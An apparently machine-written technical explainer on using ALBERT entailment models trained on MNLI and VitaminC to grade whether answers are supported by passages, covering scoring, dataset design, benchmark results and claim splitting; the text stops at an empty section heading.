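# Entailment models trained on MNLI and VitaminC as judges of whether an answer follows from a passage

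## What does an entailment judge decide?

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers first built such models to test how well software handles meaning. Many developers now use them more narrowly, as judges of generated answers. A question-answering system fetches a passage, a language model writes an answer from it, and the entailment model grades whether the answer follows from the passage.

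Take an invented passage about an invented bridge:

> The Eskwater bridge opened in 1931. A flood damaged it in 1974, and it stayed closed for fourteen months. Since it reopened, only pedestrians and cyclists have been allowed to cross it.

Someone asks what became of the bridge after the flood, and three systems reply:

1. The flood of 1974 shut the bridge for more than a year.
2. Cars have been free to use the bridge since it reopened.
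3. Repairing the bridge cost more than building it.

The passage entails the first answer, since fourteen months is more than a year. It contradicts the second. The third is neutral because nothing in the passage bears on it, though it may well be true. Researchers call the text taken as given (here the passage) the premise, and the statement tested against it (here the answer) the hypothesis. The order matters because "fourteen months" entails "more than a year", but not the reverse.

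### From two texts to three probabilities

The model receives both texts as one input: a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a second separator. Each layer of the network lets every piece of the answer draw on every piece of the passage, so "more than a year" can affect how the model represents "fourteen months" and the reverse. From the vector that ends up at the start marker, a small output layer computes three raw numbers, one for each label. These can have any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total:

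p(entailment) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

where a, b and c are the raw numbers for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Suppose the first answer about the bridge gets 3.0, −1.0 and 1.0. The three exponentials are 20.09, 0.37 and 2.72, which add up to 23.17, and the probabilities come out at 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. Only the gaps between the raw numbers count. Adding five to all three would change nothing, and the gap of two between entailment and neutral makes entailment about 7.4 times as probable (e² is 7.39). The 0.867 is the entailment score. A grader picks a threshold, often 0.5, and counts the answer as supported if the score lies above it.

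The model is trained on pairs that people have labelled, and the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to their label. If the annotators had marked the pair above as entailment, the penalty would be 0.14. If they had marked it as a contradiction, the penalty would be 4.14, and training would change the weights much more. So the score estimates which label annotators would choose, and that choice depends partly on the instructions they were given.

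An entailment model outputs three unlabeled numbers, and models order them differently. A widely used scoring script, reproduced in the documentation of RL4LMs, a software library for training language models by reinforcement learning, has to keep a list of these orders. In the ALBERT models trained on VitaminC, entailment comes first, contradiction second and neutral third. In a common RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, contradiction comes first and entailment last. If someone replaces the RoBERTa model with an ALBERT one and keeps the old index, the code will run without crashing but report the probability of "neutral" as the probability of support. The opposite swap won't crash either, and it is worse because it reports the probability of contradiction as support.

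### ALBERT and the published checkpoints

The most important judges here are built on ALBERT, an encoder, which turns text into vectors and does not write text. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a version of BERT, Google's 2018 encoder, with fewer weights. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, while BERT has separate weights for each. In ALBERT's "xlarge" size, the text therefore passes through the same layer 24 times. That layer holds about 50 million weights, and 24 separate layers of the same width would need 1.2 billion.

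ALBERT also saves parameters in the table that turns word pieces into vectors. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and vectors 2,048 numbers long, the table would take 61 million parameters. Lan and colleagues store 128 numbers for each word piece and widen them with one shared matrix, which brings the total down to about 4 million. The whole xlarge model has some 60 million parameters, against 334 million for BERT-large, which has the same number of layers. These changes save memory but not much time. According to Hugging Face's *ALBERT XLarge v1* page, the amount of computation stays close to that of a model of equal depth that doesn't share parameters between layers, because the text still has to go through every layer.

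The encoder, ALBERT, limits the judge in two ways. It lowercases its input, so "US" and "us" reach it as the same word. Lan and colleagues also capped the input at 512 tokens (word pieces), including the premise, hypothesis and markers. The script in RL4LMs cuts each pair at 500. When the passage is long and the answer is short, this removes the end of the passage, along with any supporting sentence there. Graders therefore split long texts first. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), for example, scores sentence against sentence.

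The makers of VitaminC, a 2021 fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with nearly identical evidence sentences leading to different verdicts, published their trained models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. The weights of *albert-xlarge-vitaminc-mnli* take up 235 megabytes, and a copy of the model has 58.7 million parameters. The smaller *albert-base-vitaminc-mnli* takes up 46.8 megabytes. Both are tiny by 2026 standards and will run on an ordinary laptop. The makers also published *albert base mnli* and *albert-xlarge-vitaminc*, whose names each mention only one of the two datasets.

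### What the labels meant to the people who gave them

MNLI supplies the general-purpose part of the training data. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 sentence pairs in ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, fiction and travel guides. Each worker received one line of text, the premise, and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Workers were told to rely on the line "and what you know about the world". The premises average 22 words, far fewer than a typical retrieved passage.

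For the development and test pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the first writer's intention. All five agreed on 58.2% of pairs. In one understandable disagreement, the premise reads "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and the hypothesis has the speaker enjoying cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four later workers called that neutral and one called it entailed. An individual worker's label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time. The first version of ALBERT xlarge, trained on MNLI, scores 86.4% according to the Hugging Face page. That is close to the human figure, but the comparison is loose because each worker's label also counted towards the majority it was compared with.

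For the fact-checking dataset *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them by negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general or more specific. Other annotators checked the resulting 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and marked each as supported, refuted or "not enough info". VitaminC uses the same three labels, whose names differ from MNLI's, so training a model on both datasets requires matching the two sets of labels.

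| Entailment label | What MNLI's writers had to produce | FEVER's label | Usual grade for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A sentence that is definitely correct | Supported | Supported |
| Contradiction | A sentence that is definitely incorrect | Refuted | Not supported |
| Neutral | A sentence that might be correct | Not enough info | Not supported |

FEVER's "not enough info" label doesn't quite match neutral. Neutral describes a relation between two given texts, while FEVER's annotators used "not enough info" for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute. Those claims came with no evidence sentence, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply one to train an entailment model, either from the page nearest to the claim or from a random page. A model trained on such pairs can learn to associate "not enough info" with a change of subject, which is easier to recognize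 than other kinds of neutral.

MNLI and FEVER also differ on world knowledge. MNLI's writers were allowed to use it, while FEVER's guidelines told annotators to leave it out. In the paper's example, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence is a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues wanted the label "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships, though most people would say the sentence refutes the claim. Yet they also write that "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" can refute the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, which requires knowing that Hawaii is not in Fiji. Annotators would probably struggle to draw this line the same way every time.

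### Why graders merge neutral with contradiction

Most graders ask only whether the passage supports the answer, so they don't distinguish an answer the passage contradicts from one it never mentions. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) converted eleven datasets to this two-way scheme in *TRUE*, a comparison of methods for checking generated text against a source. They labelled supported claims from FEVER and VitaminC "consistent", and both refuted and neutral ones "inconsistent". They did this partly because anyone filtering out unfaithful text needs a yes or a no, and partly because the datasets' finer labels were incompatible. The dialogue dataset BEGIN, for example, splits neutral into hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies.

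The merge also removes the uncertain boundary between refuting a claim and leaving it open. The Shakira sentence doesn't support the claim in either case.

The rule for turning the model's scores into a verdict can change the result. Suppose an answer gets raw scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8 for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which convert to probabilities of 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36. A grader who takes the most probable label counts the answer as supported. A grader who adds the contradiction and neutral probabilities gets 0.56 against support and rejects the answer at a threshold of 0.5. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same answers and report different support rates only because they used different rules.

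The entailment score alone also doesn't distinguish an answer that contradicts the passage from one that the passage merely doesn't support. A reader would want to know that a system misread the passage and said cars may cross the Eskwater bridge, while an unsupported remark about the cost of repairs could be harmless or even useful. The script in RL4LMs keeps some of this difference by subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. If two answers both score 0.10 for entailment, but one scores 0.85 for contradiction and the other 0.05, their final scores are −0.75 and 0.05. Both still fail, but the misreading now ranks well below the unsupported remark.

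### Supported, true, relevant, derived

A verdict of "supported" means that the model judged the answer to follow from the passage. People tend to infer more from it, but an answer may have or lack three other properties regardless of the verdict.

An entailment judge does not decide whether an answer is true. If the passage about the bridge had the date of the flood wrong, an answer repeating it would still be supported. *TRUE* deliberately rules out knowledge from outside the passage, partly because grading against "the real world" would depend on what each grader believes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can similarly carry a correct citation, when the cited document is wrong. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) caution in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* that an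 unsupported sentence need not be false, since one question can have several valid answers that rest on different documents.

It is easier to overlook that the judge does not check relevance. In the standard set-up it receives the passage and the answer but not the question, so a system that replied to every question by copying out the passage's first sentence should earn a nearly perfect support rate. Real systems do a milder version of this. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer, three months, has no citation. The citations are attached to the word "novel" and to the title, which was already in the question. An average over all citations counts these fully. Leaving out the question also causes trouble for short answers, because a passage cannot entail "fourteen months" until someone turns it into a sentence about the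 bridge.

Support is most often confused with derivation, which means that the answer came from the passage. Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the two differ. They had language models answer questions from a Reddit forum without any documents, then had people check each answer sentence against relevant documents that the models had never received. The documents supported 22% of the sentences from GPT-3.5 and 23% of those from Alpaca, a small open model. When the models were given the documents, the documents supported 85% and 61% of their sentences. Presumably some of GPT-3.5's sentences would have been supported anyway, because it had learned the same facts in training, but the text doesn't show which ones.

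Even a perfectly accurate entailment judge could not detect whether a language model used the document it cites. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have used the document, or it may have already known the answer and looked for something to cite, which they call post-rationalization. The judge is given the same document and answer in both cases, so its score is the same. Telling the cases apart requires running the language model again with a changed input.

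Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalized citations by planting words from an answer in another passage and checking whether the citation moved there. They found that as many as 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but they ran no control to show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and used a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. When they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three datasets built from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one built from web pages.

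In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited that summary instead. The article on Ledger was still there and still supported the answer. A judge comparing the answer with the Ledger article would have returned practically the same score before and after, since the article had not changed and the answer had lost only a colon.

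## What does training on VitaminC change?

In MNLI, the hypothesis varies while the premise stays fixed, so a model gets little practice with cases where changing one word or number in the premise reverses the right label. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built a dataset of such cases in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They wanted fact-checking models to change their verdicts as sources such as Wikipedia change. When they trained the smaller ALBERT-base model on FEVER and then swapped the evidence for a nearly identical sentence that called for a different verdict, the model's prediction changed only 56% of the time. A judge with this weakness could accept "the flood of 1974" even if the passage about the Eskwater bridge gave a different year.

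### From Wikipedia edits to labelled pairs

Schuster and colleagues built VitaminC from the edit history of English Wikipedia. They started with the 5,000 most viewed articles as of January 2020, then added the articles those referred to (about 100 for each) and every article used in FEVER. They downloaded up to 500 recent revisions per article. In May 2020 they added all articles on COVID-19, with another 41,000 revisions. They kept the before and after versions of every sentence modified in the resulting collection of about 200 million revisions.

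Most edits don't change the facts. One editor changed "stringent" to "drastic" in a sentence about quarantine in China, and another put the number of deaths before the number of recoveries. Schuster and colleagues wanted only edits that would let someone write a claim supported by one version but not the other. They trained a BERT classifier on a small labelled set to pick out likely candidates. Human annotators examined 304,671 of these and marked 107,056 (35%) as factual changes, so the classifier was evidently a rough filter. The annotators never saw any factual edits it missed.

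Then 70 native English speakers wrote claims about the factual edits, two for each edit where they could. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the reverse. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million and lowered its share of the company's sales from 66.8% to 65.4%. The first claim puts sales below 5 million and the share above 65.5%, and the second reverses both. Some edits don't concern numbers. In an article on spaying, an editor replaced a statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling the weight gain a superstition.

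When an edit only added or removed a fact, the annotators wrote a single claim and labelled it "not enough information" against the version without the fact. The 107,056 edits produced 325,724 claim-sentence pairs, about three per edit. If every claim is paired with both versions of its sentence, an edit with two claims yields four pairs and an edit with one claim yields two, so roughly half of the edits must have received only one claim.

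Real edits mostly concern facts that change often or that editors get wrong, especially quantities. In a sample of the real claims, 48% were quantitative. To cover other kinds of fact, Schuster and colleagues made synthetic revisions from FEVER. Annotators took a false FEVER claim and edited the sentence that refuted it so that it supported the claim. They then wrote a new claim that the original sentence supports and the edited one refutes. For true claims they did the same with the labels reversed. For example, a model should accept the claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks when the evidence supports it, and reject it when a fictional sentence contradicts it. The synthetic part added 163,180 pairs. Many contain false evidence, which does no harm because a judge only has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

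| Origin of the edit | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia revisions | 163,272 | 93,161 | 69,291 | 325,724 |
| Synthetic revisions from FEVER | 81,590 | 81,590 | 0 | 163,180 |

### Why each claim needs two passages

On 10 January 2010, a Wikipedia editor changed the estimated population of Beaverton, Oregon, from 86,205 to 91,757. The VitaminC claim is "More than 90K people live in Beaverton", which the old sentence refutes and the new one supports. An opposite claim, invented here for illustration, would be that fewer than 90,000 people live there.

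| Claim | Passage gives 86,205 | Passage gives 91,757 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90K people live in Beaverton | Refuted | Supported |
| Fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton | Supported | Refuted |

A model that uses only the claim must return the same probabilities for both passages, say p for "supported" and q for "refuted". Its combined training penalty for the top row is −ln p − ln q, which is smallest when p and q are both 0.5. That minimum is 1.39, or 0.69 for each pair, regardless of any cues in the claim's wording, and at least one of the two verdicts will be wrong. A model that uses only the passage has the same minimum in each column. The penalty can fall further only if the model compares the figure in the passage with the figure in the claim.

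FEVER's claims are easier than VitaminC's to judge without evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that classifiers given only the claim performed competitively on FEVER with the best models that also received the evidence. Annotators had written false claims in recognizable ways, for instance by negating a true one. If 80% of the claims containing "not" were false, training would reward a model for relying on that word, because it could get about four in five of those claims right without any evidence, at an average penalty of 0.50.

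The pairing also discourages the model from relying on what the encoder learned in pretraining. ALBERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so its weights may encode something about Beaverton's population, but a remembered figure can match at most one of the two passages.

The annotators were told to avoid copying exact phrases and values from the sentence. If the claim had been "Beaverton has 91,757 residents", a model could have checked whether the same digits appear in the passage. Because the claim has "90K", the model must read it as 90,000 and work out whether the population is above or below that.

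The Beaverton edit also left an outdated percentage in the sentence. Both versions put the population at almost 14% above the 2000 census figure of 76,129. That is about right for the old population of 86,205, but the new one, 91,757, is 20.5% above it. The new sentence contradicts itself, but it still supports the claim about 90,000 people.

### ALBERT with and without VitaminC

Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT-xlarge on several combinations of datasets and tested each version on nine measures. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row. That row gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when a contrastive sentence replaced the evidence.

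| Test | MNLI alone | FEVER + MNLI | VitaminC alone | VitaminC + MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, real revisions | 49.26 | 61.21 | 88.64 | 88.69 |
| VitaminC, synthetic revisions | 74.58 | 86.81 | 93.84 | 93.92 |
| FEVER | 70.47 | 96.81 | 75.99 | 76.80 |
| MNLI | 88.91 | 89.04 | 78.89 | 89.03 |
| Adversarial FEVER claims | 53.52 | 69.97 | 82.51 | 80.81 |
| Symmetric FEVER claims | 78.65 | 89.75 | 94.80 | 94.80 |
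| Triggers | 72.58 | 43.55 | 67.20 | 67.20 |
| ANLI | 36.38 | 37.66 | 42.66 | 40.09 |
| Verdict changed with the evidence | 63.41 | 70.44 | 89.57 | 89.80 |

The largest gain is on real revisions, where adding VitaminC to MNLI raised accuracy from 49.26% to 88.69%. The starting accuracy is slightly worse than always answering "supported", which would score 50.2% because 17,306 of the 34,481 real test pairs carry that label. However, a model trained on VitaminC should do well on these test pairs, because they came from the same process as the training pairs, with the same annotators and instructions, though from different articles.

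The last row has a similar problem. The share of changed verdicts rose from 63.41% to 89.80%, but the contrastive sentences and the symmetric claims were both made the same way as VitaminC's synthetic part. The row also counts every change of verdict, including a change from one wrong label to another. It therefore measures whether the model is sensitive to the evidence, which a good judge needs to be, but not whether its verdicts are correct.

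The adversarial claims are better evidence because other people wrote them, in a competition to break models trained on FEVER. Adding VitaminC to MNLI raised accuracy on these claims from 53.52% to 80.81%. Some of that 27-point gain comes from adding fact-checking claims of any kind, not from contrastive pairs, since MNLI contains no such claims and adding ordinary FEVER data to it brings accuracy to 69.97%. Using VitaminC instead of FEVER accounts for the other 11 points, though this comparison is somewhat unfair to FEVER because the competitors were targeting models trained on it.

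VitaminC is also much bigger than FEVER, so its advantage could have come from quantity. Schuster and colleagues tested this by fixing the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted pairs and varying how many came from each dataset. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric claims kept rising as the share from VitaminC grew. They also added ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment dataset, to FEVER. The model then reached 73% on the adversarial claims, almost the same as with FEVER alone (72.58%). Both results suggest that the contrastive design matters.

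The model kept its general ability when VitaminC was added to its training data, with accuracy on MNLI going from 88.91% to 89.03%. A model trained on VitaminC alone reaches 78.89% on MNLI, against 38.33% for one trained on FEVER alone, so VitaminC's pairs seem to cover much of what MNLI tests. Training on both datasets still gives about ten points more than VitaminC alone, which is a reason to use that checkpoint.

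Adding VitaminC to the training data raised accuracy on ANLI only slightly, from 36.38% to 40.09%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool existing models, over three rounds with a newly trained model in each, so low scores are expected, but they also show that ALBERT is far from handling difficult entailment. The abstract of the VitaminC paper reports a gain of 6% on adversarial language inference. That matches the model trained on VitaminC alone, which scored 42.66%, while the combined model gained less than four points.

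Triggers is a set of 186 FEVER claims rewritten to include words that push models towards a wrong verdict. Adding VitaminC to the training data lowered the larger model's accuracy on this set from 72.58% (135 claims) to 67.20% (125 claims). The drop could be noise, because sampling error alone can move a score by three or four points with so few claims, and the same addition raised ALBERT-base's score from 68.82% to 70.97%. Still, there is no sign that VitaminC protects the larger model against this kind of attack.

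Schuster and colleagues also ran a small test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Given a few examples in the prompt and several claims to classify, it was much less sensitive to changes in the evidence than their own models. They then had GPT-3 write claims about edits. For an edit that raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444, one of its claims added 20 deaths that the source didn't mention. ALBERT-xlarge labelled that claim "not enough information". This is an early case of a VitaminC model grading generated text, though such a small test of a 2020 model is not evidence about the language models of 2026.

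They did this on a larger scale with ALBERT-base and two text generators, BART and T5, and asked crowdworkers to rate a sample of 100 outputs per task. For BART's claims, the model's support rate was 85.83%, while the workers' average support score was 74.22. For BART's rewritten evidence sentences, the figures were 76.26% and 83.20. BART scored higher than T5 on both tasks, with both the model and the workers. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but the model's scores were higher than the workers' for claims and lower for rewritten evidence, so no single correction would have made its scores match theirs.

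### What the pairs leave out

The evidence in VitaminC is always a single relevant sentence, so during training the model never has to find the decisive sentence among others or combine two of them. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the evidence averages 43 word pieces and has 72 or fewer in nine out of ten examples.

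All the evidence in VitaminC comes from Wikipedia or edited Wikipedia sentences, and the real part draws more on popular articles. About 15% of the real claims are about COVID-19, because Schuster and colleagues collected the data in the first half of 2020.

The reasoning in VitaminC is narrow too. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) sorts 50 supported VitaminC claims by what a reader has to do to verify them. The reader must calculate or compare numbers for 30% of the claims and infer something about the situation for only 8%. Most of the others are paraphrases or shortened copies, and 4% are annotation mistakes. *WiCE* also sorts sentences that Wikipedia editors wrote and backed with a citation, and of these, 68% require inference and none require calculation. VitaminC therefore gives a model a lot of practice with figures, though later tests show that such judges still accept wrong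 numbers.

For training a judge of generated answers, VitaminC's most serious gap is probably its shortage of "not enough information" pairs. They make up 14% of the whole dataset, and the synthetic part has none. This matters because an unsupported answer is often one that the passage doesn't address.

Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) found a sign of the problem in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*. They trained RoBERTa-large on one fact-checking dataset at a time and tested it on the others. They report F1, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On FEVER claims that were either supported or refuted, the VitaminC-trained model scored 94.46. When they added claims with too little evidence, its average score over the three labels was 65.32, against 89.28 for a model trained on FEVER itself.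 ALBERT's low FEVER accuracy in the table above (76.80%) fits this pattern.

Part of that drop may come from a difference in how the datasets pair "not enough info" claims with evidence. Pan and colleagues had to retrieve a sentence for each such claim in FEVER, whereas VitaminC usually uses an earlier or later version of a sentence that does settle the claim. The overall score also doesn't separate two kinds of error on these claims. Labeling one "refuted" wouldn't affect a grader who merges that label with "not enough info", but labeling it "supported" would make the grader count a false success.

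Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested missing evidence more directly in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on VitaminC, took test pairs that all three models had classified correctly, and deleted a word or phrase from the evidence, such as a date, number or adverb, keeping the sentence grammatical. Annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was still enough to settle the claim.

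In 200 of the altered pairs, all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, but the annotators found it insufficient in 49 of them. In another 200, all three models switched to "not enough information", and the annotators agreed every time. The models split on the remaining 200 pairs, and the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 187 of those. The models' errors are mostly cases where they classify insufficient evidence as sufficient. When at least one model predicts "not enough information", that prediction is usually correct.

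Atanasova and colleagues credit VitaminC's contrastive pairs with helping models notice which parts of the evidence matter, but the benefit looks small in their own counts. When they deleted the same kinds of phrases from FEVER evidence and used models trained on FEVER, the annotators disagreed in 51 of 200 cases, compared with 49 for VitaminC. Training on additional pairs helped more. They created these pairs without human annotation, by automatically deleting evidence and labelling the result "not enough information". This training raised ALBERT's F1 on the altered VitaminC pairs from 66.57 to 75.13 and slightly raised its score on the ordinary VitaminC test.

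### Results on other kinds of text

Contrastive training carries over better to some subjects than to others. Pan and colleagues compared models trained on VitaminC with models trained on FEVER, testing them only on supported and refuted claims from other sources. VitaminC supplied more than twice as many training pairs as FEVER.

| Test claims | Trained on VitaminC (F1) | Trained on FEVER (F1) |
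|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims written by experts | 69.31 | 87.37 |
| Climate claims from the internet | 54.59 | 80.21 |
| Public health claims | 55.32 | 58.25 |
| COVID-19 claims from a Reddit forum | 70.32 | 63.99 |

The model trained on VitaminC did better only on COVID-19, which VitaminC's articles cover heavily. Why it did so much worse on science and climate is unclear. One possible reason is that nearly half of VitaminC's real claims involve quantities, while claims in those fields often require other kinds of reasoning. Adding MNLI, which covers ten genres, might have narrowed the gap, but Pan and colleagues did not add it to either training set.

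VitaminC helped only slightly on summaries of news articles. Laban and colleagues scored every summary sentence against every sentence of the article and kept the highest entailment score for each. A large model reached a balanced accuracy of 70.9% when trained on MNLI, 71.1% on VitaminC and 72.1% on both. For smaller models, adding VitaminC lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 67.9%, but raised it by 1.4 points with a second method, which learns how to combine the sentence scores.

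The difference was far larger when Laban and colleagues gave the model the whole article and the whole summary at once. The large MNLI model scored 56.4%, little better than guessing, while the model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC still scored 72.1%. This is surprising because VitaminC is a dataset of single sentences. The researchers used ready-made models that may have differed in architecture as well as training data, so VitaminC may not account for the whole difference.

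Kamoi and colleagues tested the combined ALBERT-xlarge checkpoint under conditions close to its use as a judge. They paired sentences from Wikipedia with the web articles cited for them, which averaged about 120 sentences each, and removed the cases that were easy for a weaker model. Each model scored a claim against every sentence of the article, and the highest score counted. ALBERT judged 61.5% of the claims correctly, compared with 35.8% for a RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI. Only 33% of the claims were supported, so the MNLI model must have accepted far too many unsupported ones. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 67% of the time, more often than ALBERT was.

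ALBERT does better in the comparison when the claims are shorter. Kamoi and colleagues also split each claim into separate facts, 55.8% of which were supported. ALBERT judged 73.0% of the facts correctly, compared with 57.9% for the MNLI model and 94.4% for people.

A bigger model didn't help much by itself. T5 with 3 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as ALBERT, scored 61.7% on whole claims and 73.4% on separate facts after the same training on VitaminC and MNLI. Splitting the article into longer chunks made more difference. A T5 of that size trained on ANLI judged 41.9% of whole claims correctly when it received one sentence at a time, and 75.1% when it received chunks of up to 256 word pieces.

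## How is a sentence-level model applied to long passages and answers?

The entailment models in the previous section were trained mostly on pairs of texts that are each a sentence or two long. A retrieved passage can run to dozens of sentences, and an answer can be two words or several paragraphs. To use such a model as a judge, a grader has to prepare the answer, decide how finely to split both texts, and combine the scores into a verdict. These decisions can change the accuracy by more than ten points with the same model.

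### Turning a short answer into a statement

The grader first has to combine a short answer, such as "fourteen months", with its question to form a statement. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained the text generator T5 to do this. They trained a second T5 for decontextualization, which means rewriting the passage sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name. An entailment model then tests whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement.

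In the paper's example, someone asks who plays the bad guy in the TV series *The Good Place*, and the system answers Ted Danson. The first model combines the question and answer into the statement "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". In the passage sentence, Danson's character Michael introduces the heroine to a heavenly utopia. The sentence begins with "The series", which the second model expands to include the title. The entailment model rejects the answer, even though it is correct, because nothing in the sentence identifies Michael as the bad guy.

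Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They had a question-answering model answer those questions anyway, and a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI rejected 78.5% of the resulting statements. It accepted 82.5% of the statements made from correct answers to the other questions. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 80.5%, although it had never been trained on SQuAD 2.0.

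Both preparation steps improved accuracy on all five datasets tested, compared with simply attaching the answer to the unconverted question or leaving the passage sentence unchanged. But a single rewritten sentence sometimes contains too little information to verify the answer. For a question about who sang "It Must Have Been Love", the sentence with the answer introduces Roxette as a Swedish duo. The passage doesn't mention the song until later, and decontextualization doesn't add information from later sentences.

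Chen and colleagues also examined 300 errors by a judge they had trained on both MNLI and converted question-answer pairs. The table sums their counts across three datasets.

| Cause | Accepted, but marked wrong in the dataset | Rejected, but marked right in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question conversion | 5 | 2 |
| Faulty decontextualization | 0 | 11 |
| Mistake by the entailment model | 26 | 109 |
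| Right answer, but no support in the passage | 0 | 67 |
| Support elsewhere in the passage | 0 | 31 |
| Acceptable answer with different boundaries | 23 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong answer in the dataset | 26 | 0 |

Preparation caused 18 of the 300 errors. In another 116 cases the judge was arguably right, because 67 answers had no support in the passage and the dataset's own answer was too narrow, incomplete or wrong in the other 49. The entailment model itself made 135 mistakes, and in four out of five of them it rejected an answer it should have accepted.

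Faulty conversions are rare, but some can make a useless answer look supported. In one example, the question-answering model is asked how old the vice president of the United States is and answers "Mike Pence". The converter turns this into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which many passages would support. Another question includes an explanation of how Theodore Roosevelt formed the Progressive Party, followed by a request for the party's other name. The converter copies the explanation and leaves out the answer, so the judge checks only information that was already in the question.

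A good conversion, on the other hand, makes the judge partly sensitive to whether the answer is relevant to the question, because the statement includes the question's conditions. In a poster on the same work, Chen and colleagues describe a passage that gives Venus's rotation period as 243 days. Someone asks for its revolution period, the time it takes to go round the sun, and the system answers 243 days. The converted statement keeps the word "revolution", and the entailment model rejects the statement. Without the question, the model would have had only the number to check, and that number appears in the passage.

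### Splitting a long answer

A long answer needs to be split into units smaller than sentences, since a single sentence can contain several claims. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, split a sentence about a football club signing a striker on a season-long loan into the claims that the club signed the striker and that the striker is on loan. They trained their splitter on examples from Kamoi and colleagues, who had used GPT-3.5 to break up Wikipedia sentences. The parts of one sentence can receive different verdicts, which a single score for the sentence would hide.

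*CREDENCE* (2026) splits compound claims into parts and checks each one. Without splitting, a model can label a whole claim as supported when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. Checking the parts separately reveals the contradiction, but *CREDENCE* then gives the whole claim the most common verdict among its parts, so the same claim can still be labeled as supported. A grader checking whether everything in a sentence has support should use the score of its lowest-scoring part.

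*CREDENCE* warns that splitting an answer too finely can remove words that show how certain a claim is or who made it. If an answer says that the council thinks the bridge might reopen to cars, and the splitter reduces this to "the bridge will reopen to cars", the judge will correctly reject a claim that the answer didn't make.

Such faults seem to be fairly uncommon with a current splitter. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 randomly chosen pieces of text. Five had slightly changed the meaning, three were only partly split, two contained an unresolved pronoun or similar reference, and one had produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these 11 by hand changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 pieces.

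Whether splitting a claim into parts improves the verdicts depends on whether each part has its own matching evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting with matched evidence raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points on one fact-checking dataset. There was almost no gain when every part received the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered balanced accuracy by about 5 points.

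The best size for a claim also seems to depend on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting does not help consistently across texts of different lengths and judges of different strengths. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a splitter trained to suit one judge did better than splitters that only followed a prompt. Results were lower with a second judge, though that judge may simply have been weaker.

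### Scoring every pair of sentences

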